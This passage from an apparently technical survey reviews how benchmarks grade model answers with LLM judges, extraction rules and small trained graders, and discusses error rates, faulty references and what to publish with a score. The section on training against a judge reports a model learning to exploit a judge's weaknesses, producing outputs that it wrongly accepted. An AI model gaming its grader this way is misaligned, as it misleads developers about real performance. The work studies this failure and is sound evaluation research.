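A reference helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of the reference answers in MT-Bench, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. A benchmark can therefore use a model to write its references if someone checks them.

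Some judges detected that a reference was wrong and graded the response correctly anyway. This could prevent a wrong grade when a benchmark contains an error, but it also means that the judge is no longer grading by the benchmark's answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by replacing correct references with false ones, so that a judge following its instructions would accept an answer that matched the false reference and reject the true answer. On science questions from the dataset SciQ, GPT-4o graded as the reference required in 98.5% of cases with the original references, but in only 49.8% when randomly chosen names or terms replaced them. That is no better than guessing, since half of the cases called for acceptance.

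GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same test. Letting the judge reason also helped. The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons first fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. The judges did not show this drop when the false reference matched their own answer. The randomly swapped references were often absurd, and plausible false ones caused smaller drops, but an outdated reference can also conflict with the judge's own answer.

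### Giving the judge something else to check against

When there is no reference answer, a judge can sometimes check a response against the material it should be based on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of an assistant that had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages did not establish the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

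Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a collection of claims with source texts, paying for a better judge did not make up for leaving out the source. The highest balanced accuracy without the source was 0.587, and the lowest with it was 0.775.

A source can be more useful than a reference when a task has many good answers. On news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, about the same as the 0.565 it had with no extra material. A summary can be accurate and still differ from the reference, so comparing the two is a poor test of accuracy. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

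A judge can also look for evidence itself. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), the judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge, with a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the judge searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers set both thresholds on a sample with known answers, so that the error rate among the verdicts should stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B could settle about 45% of the trivia cases without a search.

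This procedure still needs reference answers for the sample that sets the thresholds. Badshah and colleagues prove their guarantee for thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs of thresholds on the same sample weakens it, so they also report a stricter version that allows for the search. For a benchmark, leaving out the answers without a verdict can bias the score, just as dropping unparseable responses can. A limit of 20% on wrong verdicts also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, so if all the wrong verdicts were false positives, the measured accuracy on the remaining answers could still be 20 points too high.

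## Which responses do LLM judges get wrong, and in which direction?

With a correct reference answer, a judge no longer has to solve the problem, but it must still decide whether an unclear or incomplete response matches. These examples show the main types of response that cause errors:

| Type of response | Example | Intended mark | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers | Asked for the capital of Australia, the model replies "Canberra or Sydney". | Wrong | False positive |
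| Partly correct | Asked which two elements are liquid at room temperature, the model names only mercury. | Wrong | False positive |
| Right derivation, wrong final answer | The working gives 60 km/h, but the last line says 90 km/h. | Wrong | False positive |
| Equivalent, but not in the required form | Asked to simplify √72, the model answers 3√8. The reference is 6√2. | Wrong | False positive |
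| Equivalent, with no form required | The model answers √8. The reference is 2√2. | Right | False negative |
| Cut off | The working stops before it reaches an answer. | Invalid | False positive |

The intended marks follow the conventions of VerifierBench, a test set of responses that are hard for LLM judges to grade. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test set and a trained judge, also called CompassVerifier. Annotators gave a reason for each label, and the researchers sorted the reasons into 35 patterns: 11 for responses that a judge should pass, 17 for responses that it should fail, and 7 for invalid cases.

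Many of the patterns depend on what the question asks for. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, one is enough unless the question asks for all of them. An equivalent formula passes unless the question asks for a simplified one. A judge that receives only the extracted answer and the reference can't apply either rule, because it needs the question. A response can express a lot of doubt and still pass if it ends with the right option, but it fails if it never settles on an answer. A model that answers every part of a question during its reasoning should pass even if it never collects the answers at the end, so the judge needs the whole response to apply this rule.

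### Partly correct answers

Omissions are easy to overlook because nothing in the response is false. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested judges on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several answers. For each of 200 questions, one response copied the full reference and another contained only the first half of the required answers. The judges had to label each response as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the reference. This is the share of incomplete responses that they correctly labelled as partly supported:

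| Instruction to the judge | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim in the response | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Judge the response as a whole, including its completeness | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Check whether the response covers each claim in the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

A judge that checks a response claim by claim can confirm every claim and still miss what the response leaves out. Going through the reference claim by claim instead largely solves this, but it can make the judge too strict. When a model had written the answers, this method flagged most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete, though nobody had verified that they were complete. The test also favours the method, because the incomplete responses lacked exactly what it checks for. When Zhang labelled 60 responses by hand under a looser standard, checking the claims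 in the response worked better than judging the response as a whole.

### How VerifierBench selects difficult cases

To build training data for CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues started with 1.3 million responses from 53 models. Three Qwen2.5 models graded each response without reasoning first, and Math-Verify also graded responses to some mathematics benchmarks. If all of these graders agreed, the researchers discarded the response as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the remaining responses under several prompts that let it reason, and the researchers kept those on which its verdicts agreed.

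The researchers removed duplicates, open-ended questions and proofs from what was left, and people labelled about 5,000 responses. After more filtering, the test set had 2,817 responses, of which 1,092 were correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid.

Keeping only the responses on which the first graders disagreed lowers every judge's score, but not equally. At least one of those graders had graded each of these responses incorrectly. The three Qwen2.5 judges average about 60% accuracy on the test set, which is a poor guide to how they would grade ordinary responses. The selection puts DeepSeek-V3 at a similar disadvantage.

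GPT-4.1 scored 81.1%, the smallest xVerify model 79.8%, and the largest CompassVerifier (32 billion parameters) 90.8%. These figures count invalid responses as incorrect. CompassVerifier had an advantage because a quarter of its 96,832 training examples came from the catalogue of error patterns, so it had learned the annotators' conventions. It led DeepSeek-V3 by 11.7 points on VerifierBench and by 7.9 points on the hard part of an outside benchmark, VerifyBench (not the benchmark of the same name by Li and colleagues).

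### Do judges accept too much or reject too much?

Most of the responses that reached the annotators were incorrect. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may therefore tend towards false positives, and Gupta and Joshi cite this finding in their survey as evidence that judges accept too much. But models give many incorrect responses on hard benchmarks anyway, so the annotators would have seen many of them even if judges had no such tendency.

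The results on the finished test set contradict this conclusion for several judges. The published accuracy and F1 scores, combined with the number of responses in each domain, imply these approximate error rates:

| Judge | False negatives | False positives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 8% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 9% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32% | 16% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 51% | 0.23 |
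| CompassVerifier 32B | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |

LLM judges can err in opposite directions on the same set of responses. GPT-4o rejected about half of the correct responses but accepted fewer than a tenth of the wrong ones, while Qwen3 8B accepted about half of the wrong ones. These rates apply only to responses selected for being difficult.

Judges can also accept too many wrong responses on ordinary problems. In a MATH-500 comparison from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, the LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses, while the rule-based checker accepted none. People usually add a judge to recover correct responses that the rules reject, but this judge rejected more correct responses than the rules did (16.2% against 10.4%). A pipeline could instead run the rules first and send only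 the rejected responses to the judge. If the two graders' errors were unrelated, the false negative rate would fall to 1.7%, but the false positive rate would still be 33.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would then score about 85%, compared with 72% under the rules alone.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It is therefore not safe to assume that LLM judges are lenient.

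### Which types of answer cause the most errors?

Liu and colleagues also report results by type of answer. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1:

| Type of answer | Responses | GPT-4.1 | xVerify 9B | CompassVerifier 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 89.4 / 91.0 | 92.3 / 93.6 | 96.2 / 97.0 |
| Sequence | 468 | 88.3 / 43.3 | 85.9 / 29.8 | 93.2 / 74.6 |
| Number | 434 | 64.1 / 31.6 | 65.2 / 40.8 | 80.9 / 74.7 |
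| Short text | 354 | 83.1 / 64.7 | 58.8 / 34.8 | 88.4 / 79.8 |
| Formula | 343 | 68.6 / 22.9 | 63.4 / 30.0 | 79.9 / 71.4 |
| Several sub-questions | 281 | 68.3 / 44.7 | 76.9 / 50.4 | 93.6 / 89.2 |
| Yes or no | 46 | 80.4 / 80.0 | 67.4 / 70.6 | 95.7 / 95.8 |

Formulas account for some of GPT-4.1's many false negatives. The scores imply that it correctly accepted about 16 responses with formulas, while CompassVerifier correctly accepted about 86. The judges had to give their verdicts immediately, which makes it hard to tell whether two long expressions are equal. A judge that could reason first would probably reject fewer correct formulas.

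GPT-4.1's accuracy on sequences is misleading. Most of these responses were wrong, so a judge that rejected all of them would score between 83% and 90%. In one example, a model had to sort 17 words alphabetically and included them all, but its only mistake was putting "octennial" before "ocean". To notice this, a judge has to compare the response with the correct list word by word.

### The label "invalid"

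Judges also had trouble recognising responses that contain no usable answer. In one VerifierBench example, a response to a heat-transfer problem breaks off mid-word while still setting up the calculation. Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models often failed to notice such breaks, or text that repeats itself. When judges had to use "invalid" as a separate label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 74.4%, and the largest CompassVerifier's fell from 90.8% to 89.4%.

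However, the label covers faults in both the response and the benchmark. Four of the seven patterns for invalid cases describe a faulty response, such as one that is cut off or says more information is needed. The other three describe a fault in the benchmark, such as an incomplete question or a damaged reference answer. A benchmark might reasonably count a cut-off response as the model's failure, but it should not penalise the model for a damaged reference answer.

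The judges' prompt makes this worse. It says that the reference is always correct and the question valid, and adds "NEVER QUESTION THEM". It allows "invalid" only for faulty responses, so a judge that follows the prompt can't use the label to report a faulty reference.

### How the prompt changes the errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models as judges of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge received the question, the response and the reference answer. They ran each judge with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and the judges' average accuracy across the 60 combinations was 96.5%.

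That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judges supplied most of the labels. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed on a response, their verdict became its label. This settled 553 of the 600 responses, and people labelled the other 47. Even if every judge had been wrong about all 47, the average accuracy would still have been at least 90%. An error that nearly all the judges shared would also have counted as correct.

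The 47 contested responses are therefore the more informative test. Accuracy on them was only 64.4%, ranging from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss 120b.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report each judge's "leniency", which they define as the share of its errors that are false positives. This is not a false positive rate, because the denominator is the number of errors, not the number of wrong responses. Leniency can therefore fall even if a judge accepts just as many wrong responses as before, provided that it also rejects more correct ones. The table separates the two kinds of error for each prompt, using 12,000 verdicts per row:

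| Prompt | Accuracy, all responses | Accuracy, 47 contested | False positives | False negatives | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, no examples | 96.6% | 61.8% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| More detail, four examples | 96.8% | 65.0% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long, 14 examples | 96.0% | 66.3% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt reduced false positives by a quarter but tripled false negatives. If false negatives had stayed at 76 while false positives fell, leniency would have dropped only to 77%. Most of the apparent gain in strictness therefore came from the judge rejecting more correct responses.

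The long prompt produced the most grading errors, but also the measured accuracy closest to that given by the labels. The brief prompt overstated Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by about 2.1 points. The long prompt overstated it by only 0.2, because the wrong responses marked correct and the correct responses marked wrong almost cancelled out.

The long prompt also changed the grading standard. Unlike the brief prompt, it told judges to check the reasoning and to fail a response with one critical error, even if its final answer looked plausible. Some of the extra rejections may therefore be correct answers with flawed derivations.

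The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. False positives made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because a model from the same developer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote them all, but the experiment can't confirm this without answers from other developers' models to compare. Reasoning effort barely changed accuracy, which was 96.5% at the default level and 96.4% at the low level.

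### When the reference answer is at fault

If the reference is wrong, even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will reject correct responses and accept any that share the reference's mistake. Better models lose more points this way. If 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would typically lose about four points, and a perfect model would lose five.

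Gupta and Joshi collected several estimates of how common such faults are. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps in mathematical solutions, are also wrong. In a sample of questions that ask a model to write database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

References can also be incomplete. The study that found the errors in database questions also collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as false labels in training. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers were correct. They had been marked wrong because the reference left out an acceptable answer or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent one.

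A judge that checks the reference for mistakes can avoid some of these errors, but not reliably. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges given deliberately wrong references did worse than judges given no reference.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge?

All the error rates above come from fixed sets of responses. Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning, where a model answers many problems and training makes it more likely to write responses like those the judge accepted. If the judge has a weakness, the model can learn to exploit it.

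Suppose a judge accepts every output of one worthless type, and these outputs make up one in 1,000 wrong responses in a test set. They add only 0.1 percentage points to the judge's false positive rate, so nobody is likely to notice them. But in training, each one earns a reward, so the model produces more of them. If they grow to half of its outputs, at least half of its responses will be wrong but accepted.

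Huang and colleagues observed this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. Math-Verify marked each response first, and a judge then reviewed the ones it rejected. With a small general-purpose judge, the model's best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when it trained with Math-Verify alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned that judge to grade more accurately. On a fixed set of responses that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But the model trained with it reached only 55.6%. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training problems at regular points during training. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's marks rose sharply above GPT-4o's. The model had begun to produce more outputs that the judge wrongly accepted,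 and its real accuracy then collapsed.

The original judge did not cause such a collapse, but separate tests found that it had similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to discover them. Another run used a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model as the judge, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its marks stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. Judges that write out their reasoning may be easier to mislead, but xVerify also differed in size and training data.

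Errors that a model can't exploit usually do less damage. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analysed when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model learns more slowly when J is above zero, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse below it. In theory, enough extra training should therefore make up for a mediocre judge if J is above zero. However, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random grading errors while training two small Qwen models on GSM8K, and the loss in accuracy persisted even with much more compute.

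Training with a strict grader can also limit how much a model improves. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, excluding those with whole-number answers, which rule-based graders handle best. The model scored 63.1% on MATH-500 when Math-Verify supplied the training rewards and 82.2% when the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier did. Math-Verify graded the final test in both cases, so CompassVerifier's leniency can't explain the difference.

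## What should count as correct, and how should a benchmark grade it?

A grading error is a departure from some convention about which responses deserve credit. Researchers disagree about whether to give credit in two common cases: when a right answer is in the wrong format, and when it rests on faulty reasoning.

### Is a missed format a wrong answer?

Suppose a prompt asks for a single letter and the model replies with a paragraph that ends by choosing B, the correct option. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it "should not confound" a score for knowledge, mathematics or reading comprehension. *EuroLLM-22B* takes the same position on minor formatting differences, such as bold or italic type, and would leave formatting to tests such as IFEval, which measures how well models follow explicit instructions, such as avoiding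 a certain word.

The EuroLLM results support this separation. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B scored almost the same on IFEval, at 82.8%, 81.9% and 80.7%. But in the GSM8K comparison with human marks, the extraction rules lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by more than 30 points each and Gemma's by only 11. The lost points are therefore a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions in general, and mostly reflect how well its usual way of writing answers fits one set of extraction patterns.

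Other researchers count a missed format as a failure. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which combines 54 existing benchmarks into one searchable collection, marks failed extractions wrong, partly because they reflect a failure to follow instructions. A score that ignores format would also overstate how well the model would work in a program that reads the answer from a fixed field, because the program couldn't use a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

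*TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, gives zero to any free-text response from which no answer can be extracted. The zero is deliberate, because the benchmark is meant to test both "producing an answer and producing the right answer". A model that hedges therefore gets the same mark as one that is confidently wrong. This rule is easier to defend than rejecting an answer letter because it is in bold, since a response that never settles on an answer contains nothing to credit.

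Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice test accepts only a letter. OpenAI's o3-mini got 33.5% on it, the lowest score of the ten models and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the same model answered in free text, an LLM judge gave it an average of 0.60 out of 1, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and behind only GPT-4o. The free-text test also has no options and allows partial credit, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap. But Wang and colleagues report that o3-mini often wrote prose instead of a letter, and its multiple-choice F1 score was 0.47, well above its accuracy. That happens when a model is usually right if it gives a letter but often gives none. If its errors were spread evenly over the letters, about 80% of the letters it gave were correct.

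The right convention depends on what the score is meant to measure, and a benchmark can easily publish accuracy both with and without the format requirement. If 800 of 1,000 responses contain the right answer and 720 of those also follow the required format, the model's accuracy in mathematics is 80%, and a program could extract the right answer from 72% of its responses. The second figure is meaningful only if the prompt states the format and the checker accepts everything that the real program would accept; otherwise, it measures gaps in the checker.

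### Does a right answer need sound reasoning?

Most benchmarks give full credit for a correct final answer, however the model reached it. One reason is that the reference usually contains only the answer, so a judge has nothing to compare the steps with. Many problems also have several valid solutions. Checking an unfamiliar one takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem, and plausible reasoning can mislead a judge.

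The main objection is that this rewards luck. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a test's questions and guesses the rest will score about 70% if there are four options and 64% if there are ten. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared ways of spending extra computation on mathematics problems and avoided multiple-choice tests for this reason. Mirzaei instead used problems whose answers are numbers or formulas, which a model can rarely guess. This removes most of the luck without grading the reasoning, although a model can still recall a memorised answer or make two mistakes that cancel out.

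In some tasks, the process is part of what the user needs. *CXBench* (2026) tests AI agents that handle customers in regulated industries. Its judge receives the task, a checklist and a record of what the agent did, and checks, for example, that the agent made the required disclosures and did not promise an outcome it couldn't support. One failed item, even a minor one, fails the judge's part of the grade, so an agent that paid the right refund but left out a required disclosure would fail. The judge is checking actions that affect a customer, not the working behind a numerical answer.

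Legal analysis falls in between, because a lawyer needs the argument as well as the conclusion. *PLawBench* (2026) scores the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the cited statutes separately, so a reader can see when a model reached the right conclusion from the wrong law. When a reference contains both a value and an explanation, Wang and colleagues average the scores for the two parts. A right value with a worthless explanation then scores 0.5, the same as a wrong value with a perfect explanation. Separate scores avoid this ambiguity and keep the judge's errors about the reasoning out of the accuracy figure.

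### Rules first, then a judge

Once a benchmark has settled its conventions, it has to apply them cheaply and consistently. One option is the hybrid grader that Huang and colleagues used in training, which sends an LLM judge only the responses that Math-Verify rejects. On their labelled mathematics responses, the hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct responses than rule-based grading alone, and over 98% of the responses it accepted were correct.

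The size of the gain depends on the judge. Math-Verify accepted about 93% of the correct responses from the larger reasoning model, so a judge could add at most about 7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge that Huang and colleagues used in their main training run accepted 49% of the correct responses that Math-Verify had rejected, which would add 3.4 points. General-verifier, a judge of the same size trained for this task, accepted 86% and would have added about 6 points.

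A small judge that grades everything can do worse than the hybrid, which runs the rules first, because the judge sometimes overanalyzes simple cases and gets them wrong when the rules get them right. A stronger judge should make fewer of these mistakes, but running the rules first would still save money.

The hybrid took 25.7% more time when Huang and colleagues used it in training. In a benchmark, the extra time would depend on the tested model's accuracy. If the rules accept 93% of correct responses and no wrong ones, the judge reads about 16% of the responses from a model whose true accuracy is 90%, but 81% from a model whose true accuracy is 20%. Nearly every wrong response reaches the judge, so the judge's leniency still affects the score.

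Sending only unparseable responses to the second grader uses less compute but improves grading little, on multiple choice and on other tasks. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this with their trained encoder, agreement with their LLM judge rose by 2.6 points on mathematics, compared with 6.6 when the encoder graded every response. On questions about a passage, it rose by 2.2 points instead of 16.2.

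### Asking the model for its answer again

Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration to avoid searching a long response for the answer. The tested model receives the original question and its own response, followed by the word "Answer:", and completes the line without further reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, the software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and for open questions it uses a simple rule to extract the answer from the short completion.

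On MMLU, this gave higher scores than the best extraction rule for each model. The last column is calculated from the share of outputs that stopped before the model had finished reasoning, and the share of those that the best rule had already marked correct:

| Model | Best rule | Regeneration | Gain | Most that unfinished outputs could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
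| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| R1-Llama | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| R1-Qwen3 | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 | 5.1 |

Regeneration can produce an answer even when the original output never reached one. For four of the five models, this could account for the whole gain, but only if every unfinished output ended up with a correct answer. For Qwen3-32B, at least 3.2 points of the 5.0-point gain must have come from finished outputs.

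An answer that first appears in the second call may not reflect the original response at all. Qwen3-32B gets 78.4% on MMLU without any reasoning, so it can often answer the question from scratch. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can also differ from one stated explicitly in the response. They checked 300 outputs for which the rules and regeneration gave different answers, and regeneration matched the human reading far more often than the rules did. But their results exclude responses with no definite answer, where regeneration is most likely to invent one.

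Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for the second call, because stating the final answer is part of the task. Another model may contribute its own knowledge. R1-Llama scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B regenerated them, though the higher score may only mean that Qwen3-8B read the responses better.

On MMLU-Pro, the method also beat the toolkit's extraction rule by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On GSM8K, it beat every rule for four of the models, but for Qwen3-8B one rule scored 91.9% and the method scored 91.1%. The method requires a second call for each question, in which the model rereads its whole response but writes only a few words.

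### Extracting the answer without seeing the reference

Wang and colleagues grade in two stages so that the reference answer can't influence the extraction. First, GPT-5.4 extracts the answer from the response, using the question and an outline of the reference answer with all the values masked. Fixed rules then compare the extracted values with the reference.

Suppose a question asks when the largest spike occurred and how high it was, and the reference answer is 14:30 and 50. The outline tells the extractor to look for a time and a number. If the response says the spike reached 46 at about 14:00, the extractor returns those two values. The time is within an hour of the reference and gets full marks. The number is 8% too low and gets half marks, because the rules give full marks for an error of up to 5% and half marks for up to 10%. The response scores 0.75. An LLM judge grades only written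 explanations.

The extractor also doesn't receive the time series, so it can seldom work out the answer itself. This makes it much less likely to answer questions on the tested model's behalf, as xFinder, the trained extractor described earlier, did. Other researchers can inspect each extracted value and recalculate the scores with different tolerances. This may well be useful, since a one-hour tolerance is generous for server data recorded every second but strict for monthly records.

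The extractor may still work more reliably on some models' responses than on others'. Wang and colleagues therefore report how often extraction succeeded for each model. They also repeated part of the grading with an extractor from another model family to check that the ranking stayed the same.

Researchers can also test the extraction step on its own. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write Chinese court judgments, tested its extractor on 5,000 passages with manually checked answers. The extractor averaged 99.41% accuracy over three runs, or about 30 errors per run.

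Extracting and grading an answer in a single call is cheaper, but gives less protection against the judge copying the reference answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.4 extracts the stated answer and then grades it. The prompt tells it not to correct, infer or improve the answer, but also contains the correct answer, so the protection depends on the judge following its instructions. Masking the reference during extraction prevents copying without relying on those instructions.

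### A small grader that reads the whole response

Running a large judge on every response can be too expensive for a benchmark with many models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a smaller judge, BERT-as-a-Judge, which is an encoder with only 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the response and the reference answer as input, and outputs only the probability that the response is correct. It needs about 200 milliseconds per response on a laptop processor, so it could grade 10,000 responses in just over half an hour.

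The researchers trained it on about a million responses labelled by their LLM judge, which took about 20 GPU hours. For multiple choice and mathematics, 100,000 examples and 2 GPU hours worked just as well. This table shows how often three graders agreed with the LLM judge:

| Benchmark | Rules | Trained encoder | Qwen-3 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
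| GSM8K | 94.4% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 87.7% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 72.3% | 89.3% | 81.1% |
| CoQA | 67.0% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

The encoder nearly matches a judge about 70 times its size on most of these tests, and beats it on SQuAD-v2 and CoQA, two sets of questions about passages. Part of that lead may come from learning how the labelling judge tends to grade, since that judge labelled both the training and test data. The AIME figure is less impressive than it looks because about 80% of the AIME 2024 responses were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have reached 80%.

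The encoder also worked well on responses from models that were not in its training data. When the researchers left out whole model families, agreement usually fell by less than a point and at most by about three. The format of the training responses had a larger effect. On unformatted answers about passages, agreement was 84.3% when the encoder had trained only on responses that followed the "Final answer" instruction, compared with 91.6% when it had trained on unformatted ones. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore recommend the version trained on free-form responses. They tested the encoder mainly on English questions with clear answers, so it is not yet a general replacement for a judge.

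Users of larger judges can also save money by switching to a model of about 10 billion parameters and not having it reason before its verdict. In the same study, such reasoning did not improve the judge's accuracy, and larger models did little better. These results may not hold for long formulas or other answers that are hard to compare.

### Which arrangement suits which answer?

The best choice depends mainly on how many ways there are to write a correct answer, and on whether the reasoning is part of the task:

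| Type of answer | Suitable arrangement | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short number or formula | Rules first, then a judge that sees the question for rejected answers | Units, rounding and any required form |
| Multiple choice | An extractor that accepts the letter or the option's text, then exact match. For large runs, a trained encoder | Responses that choose no option, or whose letter and text conflict |
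| Name or short phrase | A judge with the question, the reference and a list of accepted variants | Missing or extra items |
| Long derivation with a short answer | Extraction without the reference, then rules or a judge | Answers in several parts, and symbols defined earlier in the response |
| Legal analysis or another argument | A judge with a detailed marking scheme and separate scores | Agreement with experts on each score |

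For a long derivation, the extractor could return the answer along with any definitions or units needed for the comparison. A judge or person who sees the whole response could settle disputed cases.

A single reference string is not enough to grade a response when the answer is an argument. *GreekBarBench* (2025) contains legal questions that require free-text reasoning, and it scores the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. In its more detailed setup, legal experts mark the passages of the reference answer that matter for each score, and the few words within them that a correct answer must cover. The judge first checks whether the response covers these points and then assigns the scores. This should make omissions easier to catch than with general criteria alone.

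The judge also has to suit the task. To choose its judge, *PLawBench* had three legal experts grade responses to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. It then picked Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the model whose scores correlated best with the experts'. Correlation is a sensible test if the aim is to rank responses, but it doesn't detect uniform leniency, since a judge that scored every response ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

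### What to publish with a score

Readers can interpret an accuracy figure only if they know how the benchmark produced it. For an invented run, the necessary details would fit in a short table:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Pattern set 1.3, which takes the last match |
| Judge | Exact model version, temperature 0, full prompt attached |
| Text the judge saw | Question, reference and final message, without the separate reasoning |
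| Unparseable responses | Model X: 4.1%, of which 2.9% were cut off. Model Y: 0.3% |
| Scores under two graders | Model X: 71.8% with rules, 76.4% with the judge |
| Human audit | 200 responses on which the graders disagreed and 200 on which they agreed |
| Stored data | Every response, extracted answer and mark |

Some projects already publish much of this. *EuroLLM-22B* names its three judges and prints the prompt. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* gives the judge's version, provider, temperature and prompt. It also separates faults in the judge from faults in the tested model. It excludes a question from the score if the judge's software fails, though this never happened in the published run.

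The exact text given to the judge matters because "the response" may or may not include the model's separate reasoning. Software may also shorten a long response before the judge reads it, and the judge can't credit an answer that was cut off.

A benchmark should report the share of unparseable responses separately for each model. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports how often extraction found a boxed answer, how often it needed another rule, and how often it failed. Wang and colleagues distinguish complete, partial and failed extraction.

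Grading the same answers with more than one model can reveal grading errors that a single score would hide. Jo and colleagues had five models judge the same Qwen3-32B answers to trivia questions, using OpenAI's SimpleQA grading prompt. Three of the judges gave accuracies between 47.6% and 49.5%, but Qwen3-32B, judging its own answers, gave 3.1%, and R1-Llama gave 93.9%. A human check of samples confirmed that Qwen3-32B was rejecting correct answers and R1-Llama was accepting wrong ones.

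People can then concentrate on the responses where the two graders disagree, but they should also read some where the graders agree. Suppose a rule-based checker and a judge disagree on 600 of 10,000 responses. A person reads 200 of the 600 and finds that the judge was wrong on 50, which suggests about 150 errors among all 600. The person also reads 200 of the other 9,400 and finds one that both graders got wrong, which suggests about 47 more errors. Almost a quarter of the judge's estimated errors are in the group that an audit of disagreements alone would have skipped, although the 47 is a very rough estimate because it rests on a single case.

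Storing responses makes all of these checks possible later. Mirzaei released every response so that others could recheck the extraction and grading, and criticises an earlier study of the same question for releasing neither its code nor its responses. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* rescored its stored Korean responses after improving its extractor. Without them, rescoring would have required running the models again, and the new responses might have differed from the ones originally scored.
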